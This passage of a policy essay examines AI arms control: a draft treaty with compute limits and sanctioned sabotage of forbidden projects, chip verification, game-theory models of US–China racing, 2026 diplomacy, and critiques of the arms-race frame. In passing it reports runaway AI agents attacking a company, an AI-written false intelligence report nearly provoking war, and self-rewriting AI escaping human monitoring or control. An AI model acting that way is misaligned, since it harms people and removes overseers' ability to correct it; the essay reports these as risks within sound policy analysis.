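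The draft also lets a single member act against a forbidden project anywhere, including in countries that never signed. These "Protective Actions" range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, members should try sanctions and similar pressure first. Other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents, and argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent.

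The council's voting rule is a serious weakness because either the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected site, including one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto, but the Soviet Union refused. The MIRI draft keeps it, which makes the treaty more acceptable to the two countries that matter most but gives the coalition less power over them. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and might treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

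Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to adopt such a treaty. They therefore propose beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding limits as concern grows. This could also ease the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither side would have to give up much before gaining some experience of checking the other.

### What inspectors could see

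Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. AI has nothing comparable for predicting whether a system will cause harm, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks cannot yet give conclusive answers. Limits on compute avoid this problem because they depend on measuring what goes into a model instead of what it can do.

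AI hardware is easier to track than software. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Large data centers also use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

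The treaty must prevent activity on a much smaller scale than agencies can detect. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, but 1,000 would need less than 12 days. In a year, those 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of what Epoch's estimates imply for GPT-5. To find undeclared sites, the coalition would therefore depend on sales records, tips from intelligence agencies, and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. The IAEA's early failures came from such sites.

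Inspectors can gather more evidence at a declared data center. Power use, heat and network traffic give some indication of what the chips are doing. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Training normally requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables could rule out large-scale training while leaving them useful for other work. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the slow cables make the permitted use easier to recognize, and moving AI chips into separate buildings makes the technology less entangled with everything else.

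Chips that reported their own use would require fewer visits from inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors and cameras, or switch the chips off.

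Baker is more optimistic about the politics, at least for treaties on large-scale training. Companies and armies will worry that inspectors might steal their data or software, but the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost no more than the nuclear inspections governments already accept. This assumes that engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and that governments start with a limited system they can expand. The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. For example, American and Soviet inspectors visited sites for intermediate-range missiles before they visited sites for long-range missiles.

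Compute limits also leave research uncontrolled. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying a ban on such research. Checking is easier because researchers need compute to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose that inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. If AI systems do more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview, and inspectors will have to find out what the chips are being used for.

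### When algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a training run with *C* operations can therefore achieve what would have taken

*C* × 3*ᵗ*

operations at the start. Under a fixed limit of 10²⁴, the largest legal run is worth 3 × 10²⁴ after one year, which is the amount DeepSeek-V3 used. After two years it is worth 9 × 10²⁴, or nine times the original limit, although nobody has broken the treaty.

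To prevent this, the coalition would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level within two years. Over the same period, it would have to lower the threshold for monitoring clusters from 16 chips to fewer than two. About six months later, the threshold would fall to a single chip, and inspectors would be looking for equipment that an individual could own.

Slowing research would keep the limit on chips effective for longer. If a ban reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the limit would take more than eight years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in two. But progress can come suddenly. According to another estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. A country that secretly made a discovery of that size could get far ahead without using more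 chips than the treaty allows.

SALT I had a similar flaw, because it fixed the number of launchers while each launcher became more powerful. START I corrected this by assigning a number of warheads to each missile. A treaty on AI could assign a level of capability to each amount of compute in the same way, but the figure would be out of date within months. The draft therefore lets the head of the coalition's technical staff lower the limits at once in an emergency. After 30 days, the council would have to approve the change, and either government could veto it.

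### A speed limit and a missile limit

Amodei has proposed a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. DT Next reports that he ranked possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint testing of models before release; the speed limit; and a general slowdown or pause. He argued that a country that slowed from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would lose little strategic advantage, just as limits on missiles reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other.

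As with weapons treaties, rivals in AI can slow down together and keep their order. But slowing down shrinks the leader's advantage in capability, even if it stays the same number of months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader's system 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles once a year, the same lead makes it only 1.4 times as capable. The follower therefore has more to gain from a speed limit than the leader does.

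A country can reach a point where it has enough missiles. Once its forces can survive an attack and retaliate, more missiles add little to its security, so it loses little by accepting a limit above that point. It is unclear whether AI has any such point. If a more capable system can always defeat a less capable one, the country with the weaker system is never safe, however good that system is.

Cheating is also more dangerous with AI. A country that had hidden 50 missiles beyond the START I limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers would have gained an advantage of about 3 percent, which would hardly have affected the balance. But if two countries agreed to let AI capability double no more than once a year, and one secretly doubled it every six months, its AI would be twice as capable as its rival's after one year and four times as capable after two.

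The speed of AI progress is also harder to observe than the size of an arsenal. An inspector can count missiles once to learn whether a country is within its limit, but measuring progress takes repeated tests of systems that the country may keep secret. Measuring compute instead is a poor substitute, because AI that improves its own algorithms gets better without using more compute. If such systems tripled their efficiency every four months instead of every year, a fixed compute limit would allow 27 times the original effective training after one year, rather than three times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* adds that an AI that keeps rewriting itself may become impossible for people to understand or monitor. This is speculative, but a speed limit would be easier to check if it took effect before AI did most of the research.

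Having fewer missiles also reduces the destruction a war would cause, while limiting the speed of AI development only gives people more time for safety work.

### Whether parity can last

By the 1970s, the two superpowers were roughly equal in nuclear strength. Ferguson argues that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. This parity could last because having slightly more missiles did not help a country build the next ones faster.

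Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. He was responding to people who expected regulation to fail because countries would compete, some of whom cited the failure to stop the spread of the bomb. One important difference is recursive self-improvement. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described the hypothesis that once AI can replace people in almost every field, including AI research, progress will speed up greatly as AI systems design their successors. The country with the better system could then also improve its AI faster.

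Suppose one country's AI has a capability of 1.1 and another's has 1.0. The table compares two cases. In the first, both systems improve by 50 percent a year. In the second, each system's yearly rate of improvement is half its capability, so the rates start at 55 and 50 percent.

| Years later | Lead if both improve at 50 percent | Lead if better systems improve faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
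| 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 3 | 10% | 34% |
| 5 | 10% | 176% |

In the second world, parity doesn't last, and each country knows that a small advantage now could be decisive later. A speed limit of 50 percent a year for both countries would keep the lead at 10 percent. It could therefore make parity stable, provided each side could detect cheating early.

Leads in AI have not grown like this so far. The best model on Epoch's index has usually lost first place within weeks. Followers can also learn from the leader's ideas, and the need for chips, electricity and experiments could slow even a system that is good at research. These are reasons to expect a lead to grow slowly or shrink, but they don't prove that it will, and governments may act on the fear that it will grow quickly.

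Waiting for parity before negotiating, as the Soviets did, could therefore be a mistake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The temptation to race is strongest when they are almost level, as it is among fully informed teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. A pause is still possible at that point, but only if both governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough to outweigh the prize. Ferguson gives a different reason not to wait. He thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind, and so has more to fear from what the United States might do with its lead.

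## Rivalry and talks between the United States and China

In 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit how fast they develop it. Whether they could agree on a limit depends on what each government thinks it would gain by being first, and what it thinks both would lose if AI went wrong.

### RAND's dividing line

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the contest as a game in which two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either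 accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophes such as losing control of AI or a war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone increases its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 16. The table shows what each country can expect at two levels of danger.

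| Cost *c* | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Baseline while the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

If the harm from accelerating is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If it is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to. Greater harm doesn't change this, because in the model one reckless country creates the whole danger, so a second adds none. If each country that accelerated added a separate harm of more than 16, both would hold back whatever the other did.

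In the model, the two governments also agree on how great the danger is. If Washington rated the danger at 30 and Beijing rated it at 10, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did. Washington would expect this and accelerate too, so one government's lack of concern would be enough to start a race.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and each accelerates permanently once it sees the other accelerate. Suppose the cost is 10 and both countries earn the same from existing AI at either pace. A country that accelerates first gains 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it loses 10 in any case, because a race follows. Both countries therefore hold back if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 percent. The sooner each country can notice a change of pace, the shorter the rounds are and the easier restraint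 becomes.

Money earned before AGI arrives can undo this restraint. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, an average of nine rounds pass before it arrives. If racing together earned each country just 1 more per round than holding back together, the extra 9 would almost cancel the expected harm from the danger, and the restraint would break down. Companies do earn money from better models, so this is a serious obstacle. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared view of the danger would make cooperation attractive, but that the countries would also need ways to verify each other's pace.

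### Pausing out of self-interest

The model in Roussel and colleagues' 2026 preprint gives conditions under which a state would choose to pause development of superintelligence for selfish reasons. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI and both states suffer. The model measures the cost of that disaster against the value of a safe win, which it sets at 1. A state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if the cost is at least

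*W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *L* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s*, set at 0.85, is the chance that a racing winner keeps control. *L* is the state's chance of losing if both pause. A smaller σ makes the state with the better technology more likely to win, so σ is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The table uses this formula and a similar one for a state whose rival races. Except where stated, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1.

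| State | Cost at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, and the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90 percent chance of winning | 0 | 1.0 |
| Follower with a 10 percent chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

If losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states are in an assurance game and can sustain a pause. But if one state is far ahead and the stakes are the same, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The follower has little to lose, and cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". In their formulas, the follower's temptation to race grows as it falls further behind, so their claim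 that the temptation peaks when states are nearly level holds only for the leader.

A pause in this model is easier to accept than a ban because one of the states still builds superintelligence eventually, with the same odds as if both had raced, and because the model assumes that a state that pauses always keeps control. A government that expected the safety problem to remain unsolved for decades would give up more by pausing.

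The result also depends on what governments believe, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more concerned. They cite the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. This is good evidence that researchers and parts of the public are worried, but much weaker evidence that the American and Chinese governments are, since a government can sign a declaration without giving anything up. President Trump has since called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

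### When the prize brings the danger

Katzke and Futerman argued more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that would motivate a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. A race makes most sense if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but that prospect gives a rival that is about to lose a strong reason to attack first. An AI powerful enough to defeat a rival state may also be too powerful for its developer to control. As Roussel and colleagues summarize the argument, the states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for both.

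In RAND's terms, the argument is that the danger, *c*, grows with *A* − *B*, the difference between coming first and second. With *x* at 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is a fifth of that difference. If *c* is always more than a fifth of the difference, the countries are in an assurance game no matter how large the prize, so raising the stakes gives them no more reason to race.

A government can still deny that a larger prize brings greater danger. It might expect its own scientists to control a system that its enemies could not resist, which would make the prize large and the danger small. It might also race for a modest advantage that would not provoke an attack. The argument therefore works best against people who justify a race by saying that superintelligence would settle everything.

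Others doubt that coming first would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a leak-proof missile defense. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, governments have less to gain from racing. But a government that fears losing its deterrent, even mistakenly, may still be quicker to use it in a crisis.

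### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without an agreement. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

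The threatened sabotage wouldn't have to be completely effective. In the RAND example with a cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone comes first 70 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 66. If it knew that sabotage would cut its chance of coming first below 62.5 percent, it would expect less than the 60 it gets when both countries hold back.

But nuclear deterrence rests on a clearer signal, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a training run that could lead to dominance may look like any other. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capability is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race.

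The timing also differs, because a country retaliates for a nuclear attack after suffering terrible losses but would have to sabotage an AI project while still at peace. Suppose a rival's project has an even chance of success, success would do you 100 units of harm, and sabotage would halve the chance. Sabotage then prevents 25 units of expected harm. A missile strike with a 5 percent risk of starting a war that does 1,000 units of harm isn't worthwhile, because it adds 50 units of expected harm. A cyberattack with a 1 percent risk of starting the same war adds only 10, so the threat of one is more believable. But Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

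Nuclear deterrence also becomes more stable when each side protects its weapons, but deterrence by sabotage works only while each side's data centers stay vulnerable. Both sides have strong reason to defend or hide them. The threat of sabotage might become more credible late in a race, if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues think a government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. So the threat could become more credible as relying on it became more dangerous.

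The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on threats of force, but it would at least state in advance how much training is allowed. Without an agreed limit, each government has to guess what its rival will tolerate.

### Trying to win with export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These export controls are meant to help the United States keep its lead. They limit only one rival, whereas a positional arms control agreement limits all the rivals at once.

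The contest for a prize of 100 shows why a leader might prefer this. If both rivals accept a cap of 5 on spending, each keeps 45. If only one is capped, the other does best by spending about 17 and keeps about 60, while the capped rival keeps about 17. Together they keep less than under a joint cap, but the uncapped rival keeps more. A country that believes it can impose a limit on its rival therefore has little reason to accept one itself.

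The controls are incomplete. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China can still buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under license. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has an interest in saying that the policy works, said that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". The low orders could also mean that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to stop relying on American suppliers. Despite the controls, the best Chinese models were less than a year behind on Epoch's index in spring 2026.

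It is unclear whether the controls make a later agreement easier. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a follower with less compute needs longer to catch up in secret, so less monitoring is enough to deter it from trying. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower more tempted to race. In that case, the controls would give the United States time to be careful but weaken China's reasons for caution.

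### What the two governments agreed

Shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The White House announced the result on September 25, and China's State Council published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which agree on substance but use different names.

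| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after the November summit | Humans involved in all major military decisions, according to Bessent on television | AI in general to stay under human control, according to the foreign ministry |

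The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not just AI that surpasses people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

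In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though this was only an American official's expectation. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences.

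Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. However, Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes a written joint declaration by Trump, Xi and President Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

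The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The Czech outlet also asks what would count as human involvement, since a commander might approve a whole operation or each strike. In 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, so it needs a clearer definition of human involvement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

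Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is true of avoiding an accidental war, which neither side wants, but speed in battle is a positional advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He worried that commanders under pressure would come to rely on the AI's recommendations. The United States is expanding its autonomous forces under a new command that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in September. If waiting for a person to decide means losing a battle, each side will be tempted to let machines decide, and neither can easily tell whether the other has done so.

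Trump also told reporters after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but did not say what these regulations would require.

Military talks continued alongside the summits. Defense officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

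### Confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks (2026) classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and reduce the risk of an accidental war. It argues that the agreements are not arms control because they don't restrain innovation, change the balance of power, or include verification or enforcement.

The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987, the two countries added centers for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. These measures did not limit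 the number of missiles either side could build.

An AI channel could be useful in the same way. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI almost led to war with China. Runaway AI agents are another danger. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If such agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might suspect the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the explanation would help only if Beijing believed it, which is one reason to build contacts before a crisis.

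Measures like these can help in an assurance game but do little in a prisoner's dilemma. They are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks adds that governments can start to treat the talks as an end in themselves. It still considers well-defined communication better than none. It also sees little appetite among the great powers for new arms control since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February.

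### Why neither side wants to slow down

Trump and Bessent have both rejected a slowdown because they want the United States to stay ahead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after the Shenzhen summit. Bessent also cited security, telling CNBC that cyberattackers were using Chinese models and that the best defense was for American labs to stay at the frontier. This argument is about more than rank, since better defenses protect people whether or not another country is behind. But it makes a clearer case for keeping defensive tools ahead of attackers than for developing every kind of AI as fast as possible.

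Trump's other reason is economic. Frudd quotes him as open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". VOA reports that at the summit he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, which he called "almost completely good". In RAND's terms, he sees a large prize for coming first and a small danger, beliefs that put a government in a prisoner's dilemma. His administration could still agree to keep AI from starting a war by accident, because it sees nothing to gain from such a war.

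China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as War on the Rocks notes. The Express Tribune reported on the new dialogue under the headline *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, made the clearest argument against slowing down. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not lead to rules that hold it back, according to the Russian outlet Sia.ru, which cited the South China Morning Post.

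Gao, who was speaking as an adviser, would make an exception and restrict systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals. Many of the people who want a slowdown worry about such systems, so the two governments might agree more easily on limits for them than on a general speed limit. They would first need tests that both sides trusted to identify these systems. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be a start.

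## Arguments that AI development is not an arms race

President Trump's slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins", which Rendall and colleagues quote, assumes that countries are racing, that one of them can win, and that winning will be good for it. Critics dispute all three assumptions, and some add that talk of a race helps to start one. The evidence is much better for some of these criticisms than for others.

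### A technology like electricity

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology, similar to electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He also applied Michael Wallace's 1979 test, which defines an arms race as a rivalry that drives up both sides' military spending by more than 10 percent a year, instead of the usual 4 or 5. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defense budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of the total. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and said that countries were competing to adopt AI, not to outspend each other.

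Some of this spending has grown quickly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or 31 percent a year. But an extra $1 billion is about 0.14 percent of a $700 billion budget, so it would hardly affect the total that Wallace's test measures.

The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge, argues on economic grounds that a country can grow richer by using AI well, whether or not others fall behind. It acknowledges that the leading companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but argues that it is misleading to view countries the same way. Its main focus is on countries other than the United States and China. Arms-race language makes it seem that these countries must pick a side, when they would do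 better to find their own strengths and reduce their dependence on particular suppliers. Vietnam, for instance, combines a large domestic technology firm and research on local language models with foreign partnerships.

However, a technology can make everyone richer and still determine who has power over whom. Scharre's own history of industrialization shows this. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. That difference of about one percentage point in annual growth left Russia far behind. Europe's share of the world's manufacturing grew from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

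These figures support the view that it matters who adopts a technology widely, but not the view that it matters who invents the best version first. The Bennett School notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. If AI spreads the same way, a country a few months behind at the frontier could still end up ahead by using AI better.

Wallace's test also doesn't count against Frank's theory, which covers tailored suits and cram courses, and those aren't weapons either. Scharre himself warned of a positional contest in military decision-making. If one side automates its forces to react faster, the other has to do the same, until neither has an advantage and both have less control over a war. Stock exchanges face a similar problem with high-speed trading, but regulators can make them halt trading when prices move too fast, and no regulator can make two armies pause.

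Scharre also feared that militaries would rush AI into service before testing it properly. Schedule pressure had a similar effect on the Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. But the program's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Evidently, militaries would still have some reasons to cut corners on testing without an arms race.

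### A contest without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race. A country that takes the lead gets a temporary advantage, which it could make permanent only by conquering its rival, crippling it or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who have this in mind should say so openly.

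Critics of the arms race comparison expect any lead to be short because companies learn from their competitors' work. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before it answered. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its models, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. So an American company that speeds up may also help its Chinese competitors advance faster.

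Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. These leads depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than an idea in software. A lead in computing power could therefore last longer than a lead in algorithms.

People also disagree about who is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists research spending, manufacturing capacity, military systems and business adoption as possible measures, and warns that anyone can pick the ones that support the conclusion they want. It says the mixed evidence points to an American lead. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many Americans say China is more advanced as say the United States is, though many are unsure.

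American officials have not agreed on what winning the AI race means. According to Transformer, influential people in the Biden administration feared that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance, so they tried to deny China the chips for it. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That goal may support the opposite policy of selling chips to China, because Chinese companies would then rely on American suppliers.

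Still, a positional contest can continue without a final winner. Families can compete for better houses indefinitely, and a contest that never ends may waste more than one that somebody wins. If Arbel and Tokson are right, the prize is smaller than politicians think. That would be a reason to spend less on the contest, but it wouldn't end the contest.

The best reply to these arguments is that recursive self-improvement might make an early lead grow until nobody can catch up. Bostrom called a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that the first country to build AGI would keep its monopoly almost indefinitely. Each government might then prefer launching a system it knows is unsafe to letting its rival launch first.

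Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that gives this view some support. More than half of those who answered thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But faster progress wouldn't necessarily let the leader pull away. Arbel and Tokson think returns to AI research will diminish and that progress will depend on hardware, factories and electricity. Competitors would then catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

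The dispute is about whether a country's lead in AI grows faster than rivals can reduce it by copying. If a rival copies enough each year to halve the lead, the lead grows only if AI's contribution to research would otherwise more than double it each year. For example, a lead of 10 points on some scale of capability would fall to about 2.4 points after five years if AI would otherwise multiply it by 1.5 a year. If AI would otherwise multiply it by 3 a year, the lead would grow to about 76 points.

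Most past leads at the frontier have lasted only weeks, which supports Arbel and Tokson. But people did most of the research behind the leading models, and companies had reasons to release those models, which let rivals study them. A government that expected a decisive advantage might keep its best system secret. Even a short lead can frighten a rival that expects the leader to use force while ahead.

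### Treasure or soldiers

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts accepts that many people are trying to build AI as fast as they can, but questions whether doing so is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize is making a mistake.

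In her other analogy, rival cities are each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies bring in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so it isn't wise for a city to bring in the biggest horse just because other cities are bringing in horses.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify exposing others to great risks and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. The fact that everyone is hurrying doesn't justify either, because both depend on speed actually being the best selfish strategy.

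Some invented numbers show how her argument changes the payoffs. Suppose a city that takes in a horse full of treasure gains 50, and the other city loses 30 because it has been outclassed. A city that takes in a horse full of soldiers loses 200. The table shows one city's expected payoffs.

| Chance of treasure | Neither takes a horse | Only this city does | Only the rival does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
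| 90% | 0 | 25 | −27 | −2 |
| 70% | 0 | −25 | −21 | −46 |

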